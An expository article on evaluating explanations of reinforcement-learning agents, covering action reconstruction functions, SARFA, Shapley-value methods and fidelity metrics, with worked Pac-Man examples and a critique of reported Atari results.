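
For example, if a key with a value of 25 has a weight of 0.8 and a key with a value of −25 has a weight of 0.2, the Q-value is 20 − 5 = 15.

The network also learns to turn its lists of numbers back into pictures, so Annasamy and Sycara could draw a picture for every key. In Ms. Pac-Man, these pictures showed yellow blobs in various places. The researchers suspected that the blobs were Pac-Man and that the agent had memorised which way to go from each position.

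To check how much the pictures explained, they compared the current screen directly with the picture for each key, recalculated the Q-values from these similarities, and chose an action. They defined agreement as the share of states in which this action matched the agent's own. The best result was about 31 per cent, and the worst was 11 per cent, the same as guessing randomly among the nine actions. Even 31 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because three actions made up nearly 65 per cent of the agent's moves, so always guessing the most common one would be right more than a fifth of the time.

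Despite this low score, the pictures led to useful experiments. Annasamy and Sycara added an extra pellet right beside a route that the Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent ignored it and kept to its usual route. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. These results support the idea that the agents had memorised situations, although Annasamy and Sycara tried only a few such tests, which they made up by hand.

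Their method works only for agents built with this design, so it can't explain an already trained network of another kind. Chen and colleagues also used agreement but applied it to ordinary attribution scores, using action reconstruction functions to turn those scores into a predicted action.

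## How does an action reconstruction function work?

An action reconstruction function combines the attribution scores for one state of a game into a single predicted action. Chen and colleagues proposed these functions in September 2020 because heat maps show which features mattered to an agent but don't predict what it will do. Suppose a heat map of a Pac-Man screen is bright around a ghost to the west and two pellets to the north. The agent may be about to run from the ghost, chase it (if it has just eaten a power pellet), or go north for the pellets. The map is consistent with all three moves, so the reader can't tell from it which one the agent will make.

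Some guesses are also impossible to test. For example, Atrey and colleagues collected a claim that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. They couldn't see how an experiment would disprove a "misunderstanding". A predicted action is easier to check, because the agent either takes it or doesn't.

### Why not use LIME itself?

Chen and colleagues modelled their functions on LIME, which fits a readable model to a network's outputs near one input. They rejected LIME itself because it is slow and many of its altered copies of the input are states that cannot occur in the game.

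Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network with LIME. At that speed, explaining 1,000 states would take a week, and an Atari agent that makes 15 choices a second passes through that many in about a minute. However, the networks that play Atari games are usually much smaller than Inception, and *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) ran LIME on agents for four games, with three ways of dividing the screen into patches. LIME's slowness is therefore a nuisance but doesn't rule it out.

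The objection about impossible states is more serious. LIME switches off many parts of the input at once, so an altered Pac-Man screen could be missing half the maze or Pac-Man himself. Atrey and colleagues call such changes distortions because they alter the pixels without producing another state of the game. These screens are out of distribution, so the network's outputs for them may be poor evidence of how it plays.

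The same objection applies to some attribution methods that can supply the scores for a reconstruction. Occlusion, for example, also alters the screen, although it covers only one feature at a time. Removing a single pellet usually leaves a screen that could occur in the game, since Pac-Man might already have eaten it, but painting over a piece of wall leaves one that could not.

### SARFA

Researchers had already designed attribution methods for agents. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which scores how much each feature contributed to the action the agent chose. They designed it to fix two faults in earlier methods, and they illustrate both with a chess position.

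In this position, the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop to a square where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse for White, including the bishop move. A method that measures only the fall in the chosen move's Q-value will therefore highlight White's queen. Removing a certain black pawn makes another bishop move more attractive but leaves the value of the chosen move unchanged. A method that measures any change in the policy will highlight this pawn, although it has no part in the trap either.

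SARFA removes a feature, which changes the state from *s* to *s′*, and converts the Q-values in both states into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

Here *â* is the chosen action. If removing a feature, such as the queen, lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares don't change and Δ*p* is zero.

For the pawn, SARFA calculates the shares again without the chosen action. It measures how much these shares differ between the two states using the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. The score *S* combines the two measurements:

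$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of *K* and Δ*p*, so it is low if either is low. The table gives a worked example for an invented Pac-Man state in which the agent goes west.

| Feature removed | Q, west | Q, north | Q, east | Δ*p* | *K* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | | | |
| A pellet that matters only for going west | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
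| A bonus that is equally useful in every direction | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A ghost that blocks the way east | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The ghost is like the black pawn, because removing it only makes another action more attractive. SARFA reduces the ghost's score to 0.48, from the 0.59 it would have if *K* were 1. Any reduction is debatable, because the agent would have gone east without the ghost, so many people would call the ghost a reason for going west.

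Puri and colleagues tested SARFA by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players. The players solved 72.4 per cent of the puzzles with SARFA's maps and 56.7 per cent with no map. With maps from the two earlier methods, they solved only 40.8 and 24.6 per cent, so those maps were worse than none. (The paper describes the maps behind the lowest figure as slightly better than no map, which contradicts its results.) In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's scores matched their marks better than the earlier methods' scores did. Both tests show that SARFA picks out pieces that matter for finding the right move, but not that Stockfish found the move for the same reasons as the experts.

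SARFA is defined only for the action the agent actually takes, so it must be extended before it can be used to predict the action. The obvious extension is to calculate the score for every action, but Δ*p* is often negative for actions the agent didn't choose, and the formula then no longer works as an average. For the first pellet in the table, it gives going north a score of −1.26, although Puri and colleagues intended scores between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues also found that SARFA fails in Pac-Man when few pellets remain.

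### The three criteria

Chen and colleagues set three criteria for a good reconstruction. The first, user-invariance, requires that the predicted action not depend on who reads the attributions. A fixed formula meets this criterion automatically, unlike a person's reading of a heat map.

Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be implementation-invariant. Applied to reconstructions, this requirement means that two networks that compute the same function must get the same reconstruction, even if they compute it in different ways. Therefore, even if a reconstruction always predicts the agent's action, that is no evidence that it is faithful to the network's mechanism.

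The last criterion, proportionality to reachability, is that features the agent can reach quickly should count for more than distant ones. Unlike the other two, this is an assumption about how agents play. It makes sense in Pac-Man, where a pellet next to Pac-Man usually matters more to the next move than one across the maze. It is harder to apply to Breakout, where the paddle never touches the bricks.

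The term "reachability" is also confusing because Chen and colleagues define the score *r* as a distance, so a low score means that a feature is easy to reach.

### From scores to a predicted action

The calculation starts with an ordinary attribution method, such as occlusion or integrated gradients. Let *f<sub>a</sub>* be the part of the network that gives the Q-value of action *a*, and let *g*(*s*, *f<sub>a</sub>*)<sub>i</sub> be the attribution score of feature *i* for that Q-value in state *s*. A heat map typically shows the scores for one action. Chen and colleagues instead compare the scores for all the actions, and label each feature with the action for which its score is highest:

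$$G(s)_i=\arg\max_a\; g(s,f_a)_i$$

They call this label a behaviour-level attribution. Suppose removing a pellet lowers the Q-value by 7 for going west, 2 for going north and 1 for going east. With occlusion as the attribution method, the pellet's label is "west". The label is the action the pellet supports most, which need not be the direction in which the pellet lies.

Yeh and colleagues showed that many attribution scores are the weights of a local linear proxy. In those cases, each action has its own linear proxy, and the label indicates which proxy gives the feature the largest weight.

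The labels then serve as votes. In a *λ*-local reconstruction, every feature within a distance *λ* has one vote and the rest have none:

$$\hat a_\lambda(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_{i:\,r_i\le\lambda}\mathbf 1\{G(s)_i=a\}$$

A kernel reconstruction counts every feature, but gives the closer ones more weight:

$$\hat a_{K}(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_i e^{-r_i^2}\,\mathbf 1\{G(s)_i=a\}$$

The kernel has the same shape as LIME's, but it uses the distance between the agent and a feature within a single state, rather than the distance between the original input and an altered copy of it.

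Reconstructions are scored by agreement, the share of states in which the predicted action has the highest Q-value. Annasamy and Sycara thought that an agreement of 80 to 90 per cent would have supported their theory that their agent memorised situations, but its score was far lower.

### One Pac-Man state

The following invented state has six pellets. The middle columns show how much each action's Q-value falls when a pellet is removed.

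| Pellet | Distance | West | North | East | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | west |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | north |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | north |
| D | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | east |
| E | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | east |
| F | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | east |

The predicted action depends on how the votes are counted:

| Rule | Votes for west | Votes for north | Votes for east | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
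| *λ* = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | west |
| *λ* = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | north |
| *λ* = 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | east |
| Kernel | 0.37 | 0.04 | almost 0 | west |

The same labels can therefore support any of the three actions. If a researcher tries several values of *λ* and keeps the one with the highest agreement, some of that agreement may be due to chance, so the researcher needs to test the chosen value on new states.

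The kernel removes the need to choose *λ*, but it gives the nearest features far more weight than the rest. Pellet A has a weight of e<sup>−1</sup>, or 0.37, while B and C each have e<sup>−4</sup>, or 0.018. It would take 21 pellets at distance 2 to outweigh one at distance 1. The effect is even stronger further away, where a pellet at distance 10 outweighs a billion at distance 11. The kernel reconstruction therefore comes close to using the label of the nearest feature.

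Discounting can't justify such a steep drop. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives one step later is worth 1 per cent less, but the kernel cuts a pellet's weight by 95 per cent between distances 1 and 2. The predicted action also depends on the unit of distance. If the unit were three times as long, the kernel would give 0.89 to west and 1.28 to north, so the prediction would change to north even though the game and the network were the same.

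The researcher chooses these weights rather than deriving them from the network. A reconstruction could therefore match an agent's actions partly because the researcher correctly guessed that the agent goes for nearby pellets. One could test how much the attributions contribute by comparing the reconstruction with a rule that uses only the distances, such as moving towards the nearest pellet.

### How it differs from a tree

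Unlike a decision tree fitted to an agent, an action reconstruction function can't choose actions without the network, because it needs new attributions for every state and these have to be calculated from the network. In the example above, occlusion runs the network seven times, once on the original state and once for each missing pellet. The first run already gives all the Q-values, so the user could always look up the agent's action instead of predicting it with the function.

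An action reconstruction function tests the attributions by trying to recover the agent's choice from the labels and distances alone. If it succeeds, the attributions contain the information that matters for that choice. If it fails, a person who looks at the same labels and weighs them in the same way will also get the action wrong.

A *λ*-local reconstruction has only *λ* to adjust, while a tree learner adjusts hundreds or thousands of tests until the tree matches the agent's recorded actions. High agreement with those actions is therefore unlikely to result from overfitting. The reconstruction's errors also don't compound, because the agent itself keeps playing.

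However, even a useless attribution method could reach 100 per cent agreement. If it gave every feature the same score, the Q-value of the action itself, every feature would have the agent's preferred action as its label, although the scores would reveal nothing about the features. Real attribution methods are not this bad, but they all take their scores from the same Q-values that determine the action. Agreement can therefore show that the attributions can be used to recover the agent's action without showing that they give the right reasons for it.

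A similar problem arises in experiments with people. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses testing an explanation by asking users to predict the agent's next action from it. Such a test has to exclude explanations that mention the next action, even though some explanations need to mention it. The paper also warns that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so users would have to go through hundreds of explanations and might still not understand the agent's broader strategy.

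Other researchers have used action matching to score quite different kinds of explanation. *xSRL* (2024) summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph that predicts its actions. The predictions matched one agent's actions 63.4 per cent of the time, and 42.8 per cent when the agent was under attack.

A harder test is whether an explanation of one state predicts what the agent will do in another. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to explanations written by a language model. The researchers trained three agents to play Crafter, an open-world game. One looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. For each explanation, a second language model wrote five predictions of the form "if the state changed in this way, the agent would do that". The researchers then made each change and ran the agent to check the prediction.

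The best existing method, a dashboard that displays the results of standard explanation tools, scored 0.20 over 41 scenarios. Kim and colleagues raised the score to 0.46 by checking each claim in an explanation before showing it to the user. For example, to check the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, their system could remove the iron from the state and test whether the agent still made the pickaxe. When the language model reflected on its own draft instead of running these checks, the score was 0.18.

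These figures are not directly comparable with agreement, because each explanation leads to its own set of predictions and some sets are easier than others. But even with the checks, more than half of the predictions were wrong. This test doesn't apply to an action reconstruction function, because the function gets a new set of attributions whenever the state changes.

### What the vote leaves out

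A behaviour-level attribution records which action a feature supports most, but not how strongly. In the example, removing pellet A lowers the Q-value of going west by 7, while removing pellet F lowers the Q-value of going east by 1, but each pellet gets one vote. The scores in each column add up to 12 for west, 9 for north and 7 for east. With *λ* = 7, east wins the vote despite having the lowest total.

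A feature also gets a full vote even if it hardly affects the choice. The white queen in the chess example makes every move better by about the same amount. With occlusion, the queen's label would be whichever move it happened to help slightly more than the others.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) developed SVERL, a method that calculates how much each feature of the state contributes to the probability that the agent takes a given action. The contributions add up to the difference between the action's probability when the agent knows the whole state and its probability when the agent knows none of it.

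Reconstructing actions by adding up these contributions instead of counting votes would make agreement with the agent meaningless as a test. The sum, together with the starting probability, is always the agent's real probability for the action, so the reconstruction would match the agent in every state, whatever the agent was like. The vote can fail to match because it discards information.

Interactions between features are another problem. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that turns right at a junction. A road sign shows the destination's direction and distance, and the car turns right if it detects either the correct direction or a distance of 10 miles. If it detects neither, it chooses at random.

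| What the car sees | Probability of turning right |
|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 |
| Distance only | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

Occlusion hides one item at a time. Hiding either the direction or the distance makes no difference here, so both score zero for turning right and for turning left, and neither has a clear label. Shapley values also account for the case where both are missing, and give each item 0.25 for turning right and −0.25 for turning left. Both would then count as votes for turning right. A better attribution method can correct some of the errors that interactions cause. But the two votes would look the same if each item had raised the probability independently, so the reader couldn't tell that either item alone was enough.

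To calculate these values, Beechey and colleagues have to decide what an agent would do if it didn't know some of the features. They take the average of its action probabilities over the states that have the same known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Here *C* is the set of known features, *s<sub>C</sub>* is their values, and *p<sup>π</sup>* is the probability that the agent is in state *s′* given those values. Using this probability excludes impossible states, because the agent never visits them. Beechey and colleagues prove that the action reconstruction function has the smallest mean squared difference from the agent's action probabilities of all policies that use only the known features. It is in effect the best proxy that uses only part of the state, and SVERL compares such proxies for different sets of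 features.

The method has two drawbacks. A feature that the agent ignores can get some of the credit if it is correlated with one that the agent uses. The method also needs a separate proxy for every set of features, so six pellets need 64 proxies and 20 pellets need about a million. Beechey and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the values from samples when there are many features. Occlusion needs only one extra run of the network for each pellet, which makes it much more practical for explaining thousands of states.

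Voting also doesn't show what the agent stands to gain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes explanations that score the state's features from those that describe an action's likely consequences. Action reconstruction is the first kind. Beechey and colleagues show why the difference matters by adding that both turns at the junction lead to the destination by equally long routes. The sign explains why the car turned right but doesn't affect how far it travels.

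In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang argues that matching actions is too limited a goal for explaining agents. Yang instead looks for features that preserve the agent's reward, and tests this method on Atari games and a driving simulator. By this standard, a reconstruction loses nothing important if it picks a different but equally good move from the agent's, although this lowers agreement as much as a move that would lose the game.

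## How well did action reconstruction predict the agents' moves?

Chen and colleagues tested their reconstructions on Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout. In a simplified Pac-Man, the best reconstruction predicted the agent's preferred move in about two-thirds of states. In the Atari versions of the three games, it did so in fewer than half of states in each game.

The simplified game has a board of 20 by 11 tiles, and the network receives tables of ones and zeros that mark the position of each kind of object. Chen and colleagues recorded 7,419 frames from 30 matches of this game. For the Atari agents, which play from screen images, they recorded 6,000 frames from 20 matches of each game. A program searched each screen for known shapes, such as pellets and enemy ships, so that the attribution methods could score whole objects instead of single pixels.

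Reconstructions give more weight to features close to the agent, so each game needs a measure of distance. For Pac-Man, Chen and colleagues added the horizontal and vertical distances, which ignores walls. For Space Invaders, they used the straight-line distance, because nearer enemies are more dangerous. For Breakout, they counted the bricks between a given brick and the paddle, and added one. They describe these measures as intuitive rather than optimal.

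They checked the Pac-Man measure by altering all the features at a given distance at once and recording how often the network's choice changed. Altering distant features rarely changed it, which supports giving those features less weight.

### The scores

These agreement scores come from the paper's appendix and are for the *λ*-local reconstruction, in which every feature within a distance *λ* has one vote. Each score uses the best value of *λ*. The attention network is the kind of agent Annasamy and Sycara designed, which compares the screen with stored keys.

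| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grid | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Pac-Man, images | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Pac-Man, attention network | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Space Invaders | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Breakout | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The kernel reconstruction, in which a feature's weight falls smoothly with distance, scored about the same on the grid but mostly lower on images:

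| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grid | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Pac-Man, images | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Pac-Man, attention network | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Space Invaders | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Breakout | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

On the grid, the agent has four moves, so random guessing would score 0.25. The three gradient methods scored hardly better, between 0.27 and 0.30. Chen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad and integrated gradients score poorly because they run the network on states that cannot occur. The baseline for integrated gradients, for example, was a grid of zeros, which has no walls and no Pac-Man. This doesn't explain the low score of plain gradient saliency, which uses only the real state. A possible reason is that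 a pellet is either present or absent, and fading it very slightly may have quite a different effect from removing it.

Chen and colleagues recommend occlusion because it did best in most of their comparisons. Its advantage over the gradient methods is large on the grid, but on the three ordinary Atari agents it never beat the next-best method by more than 0.02, and on Space Invaders it scored lower than a gradient method under both rules. The paper's main text gives different scores for some of the same experiments, such as 0.37 instead of 0.40 for image Pac-Man and 0.34 instead of 0.38 for Space Invaders. These discrepancies are larger than most gaps between occlusion and the closest competing method on the Atari games, so the ranking of the methods on those games is uncertain.

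SARFA came close to occlusion on the grid with the kernel but fell well behind with the *λ*-local rule. Near the end of a match, when little food remains, it often labels nearby pellets with moves the agent doesn't make. Chen and colleagues suspect that the part of SARFA's formula that measures changes among the other actions dominates, but they don't know why the amount of food would cause this.

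### What a simpler rule might score

The Atari games have more varied controls, with nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man, six in Space Invaders and four in Breakout, so random guessing would score about 0.11, 0.17 and 0.25. The best reconstructions clearly beat these figures, but this is a weak standard because agents use some actions much more than others. If the Breakout agent moved left in 45 per cent of states, always predicting "left" would score 0.45, almost the same as the best reconstruction. The tables do not include a score for always predicting the most common action. For the Ms. Pac-Man agent that Annasamy and Sycara studied, that strategy would have scored at least 0.22.

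The scores look best for the grid, where the more important missing comparison is with a rule of moving towards the nearest pellet. Chen and colleagues illustrate the labels with a state in which the agent goes west. Occlusion labels the food to the west "west" and the food to the north "north". If most labels point towards the food in this way, the nearest-pellet rule might score close to 0.68 without using the network. The gradient methods used the same distances and did badly, so distance alone isn't enough. But their labels often pointed away from the food, so their results don't show how well the nearest-pellet rule would do.

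The choice of settings also inflates the scores, because Chen and colleagues picked the best *λ* and attribution method using the same states on which they report agreement. Suppose ten settings would each match an agent in 35 per cent of states in the long run, and the sample contains the equivalent of 250 unrelated states. Chance would typically shift each score by about 3 percentage points, and the highest of ten independent scores would average about 40 per cent. The real samples have thousands of frames, but consecutive frames are so alike that they provide much less information than the same number of unrelated frames would.

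Tuning can't explain the result for the grid, since the kernel has no *λ* to choose and scored slightly higher. Tuning could explain part of the gap between 0.40 and 0.32 on image Pac-Man, but so could the unit of distance. If the program measured distance in pixels, a pellet 30 pixels away would have a weight of e<sup>−900</sup>, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

All the Pac-Man scores in the tables count only votes from food. Chen and colleagues plotted agreement for ghosts and other features separately, but a player normally considers food and ghosts together. When the agent runs from a ghost, the votes from food may well favor the wrong move. Counting votes from every feature might raise the scores, or lower them if the ghosts' labels are less reliable.

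### The comparison with the attention network

Annasamy and Sycara tried to predict their agent's actions from pictures of its stored keys, and their best agreement was 0.31. Chen and colleagues report 0.39 for the *λ*-local reconstruction in their main text and conclude that their simpler method does better. In their appendix the best score is 0.33, which reduces the improvement from 0.08 to 0.02. The kernel reconstruction scored 0.30 or 0.31, no better than Annasamy and Sycara's result.

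The 0.31 comes from Annasamy and Sycara's own paper, so the two methods were probably tested on different states. Occlusion also has much more access to the network, which it reruns for every object on every screen, so a small improvement is not very impressive.

### Agents that don't estimate Q-values

The paper defines agreement for a network that estimates a Q-value for each action. According to its appendix, however, the Atari agents learned by A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). An actor-critic agent outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of how good the current state is, but it doesn't normally estimate a Q-value for each action.

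Action reconstruction can still work, because the attribution methods can score the action probabilities. But agreement then means that the reconstruction matches the most probable action. Actor-critic agents often draw their actions at random from these probabilities, so an agent may take a different action even when the reconstruction matches.

These networks also contain an LSTM, a layer that carries information from earlier frames. An agent might move left because of something that appeared on screen a second ago, and attributing the move to the current screen would not reveal this. This limitation and the difficulty of finding objects in an image are plausible reasons for the lower scores on the Atari games.

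The appendix also probably swaps the agents' average rewards for two games. It gives 539.30 for Space Invaders and 1,808.45 for Breakout, but the highest possible score in Atari Breakout is 864.

### How far ahead does the agent look?

Chen and colleagues interpret the best *λ* as a measure of how far the agent sees into the future. As a share of the greatest possible distance, it was 0.15 on the Pac-Man grid (about four steps), 0.27 on image Pac-Man, 0.01 on Space Invaders and 0.60 on Breakout. They infer that the Pac-Man and Breakout agents consider features within a certain horizon, while the Space Invaders agent only has to deal with the closest enemies.

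The best *λ* also depends on how the votes work. An open grid has 4 tiles at distance 1, 16 at distance 4 and 40 at distance 10, so as *λ* grows, the many distant pellets start to outvote the few close ones. This would lower agreement even if the agent planned much further ahead. The grid agent learned with a discount factor of 0.95, so a pellet 10 steps away was still worth about 60 per cent as much as one it could eat immediately. Chen and colleagues' experiment altering the features at each distance is better evidence of how far ahead the agent plans, because it directly measures the effect on the network's choice.

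The value for Space Invaders is especially hard to accept. An Atari screen is 160 by 210 pixels, so if distances cover the whole screen, 1 per cent of the maximum is less than three pixels. An enemy that close would already be on top of the player, so almost no enemies would vote, and the formula doesn't determine which action wins when no action has any votes. A program that always picks the first action in a tie would predict the same move in nearly every state. The reported agreement might then mostly measure how often the agent chose that move.

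### Do agents learn to survive before they learn to eat?

Chen and colleagues also used agreement to follow an agent's progress. They compared a network with random weights and four networks at different stages of training on the Pac-Man grid. The four won 0, 8, 49 and 90 per cent of 100 test matches. They used occlusion and calculated agreement separately for each kind of feature.

The network that never won already had about the same agreement for ghosts as the better-trained networks, and more than the random network. Its agreement for food was weaker. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent first learns to avoid ghosts and only later to eat food. Agreement for scared ghosts, which Pac-Man can eat for extra points, rose with the success rate. They take this as a sign that the agent gradually learned to chase these ghosts.

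This is a sensible order for learning the game, but agreement between labels and actions doesn't show whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or approaching it. If a ghost to the west makes the agent more likely to go west, occlusion labels the ghost "west", and the label matches the action when the agent runs into it. To show avoidance, a researcher would also have to check that the labels point away from the ghosts, or count how often the agent moves away from a nearby ghost. The study also has only one network for each success rate, so some of the differences could be peculiar to these networks.

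### What happened to the method

No later paper up to 2026 appears to have used action reconstruction functions. Chen's *Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the measure *λ*-alignment, but this name doesn't seem to have caught on either. Rishav et al.'s *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar-sounding term for attributing an agent's actions to recurring segments of its behaviour rather than to features of the state.

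Researchers have since predicted agents' moves in other ways, with much higher scores. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, divided each screen into single-colour patches and fitted a decision tree to the patches' positions and speeds. Their agents used Rainbow, an improved form of Q-learning. In a harder version of the test, the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

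| Game | Best action reconstruction | Decision tree | Decision tree, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Breakout | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The agents are different, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The trees also had the advantage of learning from the agents' recorded moves. In the easier version, the recorded games differed only in how long the agent waited at the start, so many of the states may have been nearly identical. Sieusahai and Guzdial don't report the score for always guessing the most common action either. They used their software's default settings, which don't limit tree depth, so the trees may be too large to read.

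They tested whether the features that mattered to their proxy also mattered to the agent. Using a group of 100 trees, they found the 10 per cent of patches that most influenced its prediction and replaced their values with values from other states. The agent changed its action in 95 per cent of cases on Ms. Pac-Man, 70 per cent on Space Invaders and 93 per cent on Breakout. This test is more demanding than measuring agreement, but it needs a comparison with replacing other patches, because changes this large might alter the agent's choice whichever patches they affect.

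Yang tested the objection to matching actions in the driving simulator Duckietown. One method, which looks for the parts of the image needed to reproduce the agent's steering, highlighted the white lines on both sides of the road and the yellow line in the middle. Another, which only has to preserve the agent's reward, mostly highlighted the white line on the right. The agent drove about as well without the yellow line, but much worse without the right-hand white line.

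Yang then trained a new agent on roads without a yellow line, and the action-matching method still highlighted the line. Yang sees this as proof that the line is irrelevant to the agent's decisions. But a network can respond to an object it never saw in training, so the line may still have affected the exact steering angle. In Yang's experiments, yellow lines also seemed to make it easier to reproduce the agent's actions precisely. The line could be part of why the network steered by 0.12 instead of 0.15, even if it makes no difference to the reward. Yang accepts that features found by matching actions help people predict what an agent will do.

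The agreement measure remains in use under the name "fidelity". *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* and Qian and colleagues both take the formula from a 2025 paper on SILVER, an earlier proxy method, rather than from Chen and colleagues.

Qian and colleagues also found that fidelity and reward diverged in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A decision tree matched one agent's action in 78 per cent of states, and a logistic regression did so in 73 per cent. When the proxies played by themselves, the tree earned 46 per cent of the agent's reward and the logistic regression earned 198 per cent. They therefore use reward as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary check.

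## Does a close match hold beyond the inputs on which it was tested?

A fidelity score is measured on a particular set of inputs, and the same proxy and network can get a very different score on another set.

Suppose a network sets credit limits at a tenth of a customer's income, up to a maximum of 5,000, and a proxy uses a tenth of income with no maximum. If nobody in the test set earns more than 50,000, the two always agree on it and fidelity is perfect. For a customer who earns 80,000, the network gives 5,000 and the proxy gives 8,000. Testing more customers who earn 50,000 or less wouldn't reveal the difference, because the maximum doesn't affect their limits.

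A proxy can also stop matching the network when inputs combine familiar values in new ways. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives the example of a network that outputs yes when feature *x*<sub>2</sub> is at least zero, and a proxy that outputs yes when *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least zero. If the two features always rise and fall together, the proxy has perfect fidelity, although it relies on the wrong feature. If the features become independent and each is positive half the time, the proxy matches the network only half the time.

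Networks themselves can agree on familiar inputs and differ elsewhere. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or failed on both counts. A network could therefore learn to count brackets or to check the nesting. All 270 were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar kinds of string, but on strings with equal numbers and bad nesting they fell mainly into three groups:

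| What the network does | (()) familiar | (()( familiar |)( new | ))(( new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the brackets | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| Checks the nesting | valid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| Looks only at the first bracket when the string is unfamiliar | valid | invalid | valid | invalid |

A proxy that matched one of these networks on familiar strings would match the others almost as well, so its fidelity on those strings couldn't show which rule the network would follow on new strings. The third group is the most worrying for an auditor. These networks must have used some other rule on familiar strings, because checking only the first bracket misclassifies half of the invalid ones.

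### Simplified transformers on nested brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether proxies keep matching a network on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They scored the networks on closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after the brackets they close.

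To choose a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. After "([{}]", for example, the only unmatched opening bracket is "(", so the answer is ")". The network finds it with attention, computing a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another list called a key for each position it can attend to. It gives more weight to positions whose keys better fit the query. In these networks, the first layer roughly computes how deeply each position is nested, and the second uses that depth to find the right bracket.

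Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways and left the rest of the network as it was:

- **Projection** reduces the keys and queries from 32 dimensions to a few, keeping the directions in which they vary most.
- **Clustering** replaces each key or query with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- **One-hot attention** puts all the weight on the position with the highest score.

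They fitted the projections and clusters to 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention doesn't need any data.

| Test strings | Network's accuracy | Projection and clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with different bracket types | Perfect or nearly so | Close match | Close match |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Worse match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Worse match | Worse match, but slightly more accurate than the network |

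With only four dimensions, the projected proxy made nearly the same predictions as the network on familiar structures, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones. The familiar structures were all short, so Friedman and colleagues tested new short structures and new long ones separately. The proxies matched the network less well on both, so length alone can't explain the gap.

The errors suggest what the projection left out. One of the strongest patterns in the keys and queries encodes whether the depth is odd or even. This is often enough to find the right bracket, but it doesn't distinguish a depth of 1 from a depth of 3. After "([{}]", a proxy that confused the two could pick "{" instead of "(" and predict "}". The network also represents depth in finer detail, which it needs on harder strings. Even a proxy with eight dimensions failed on some strings at depths of 11 and 12 that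 the network handled correctly.

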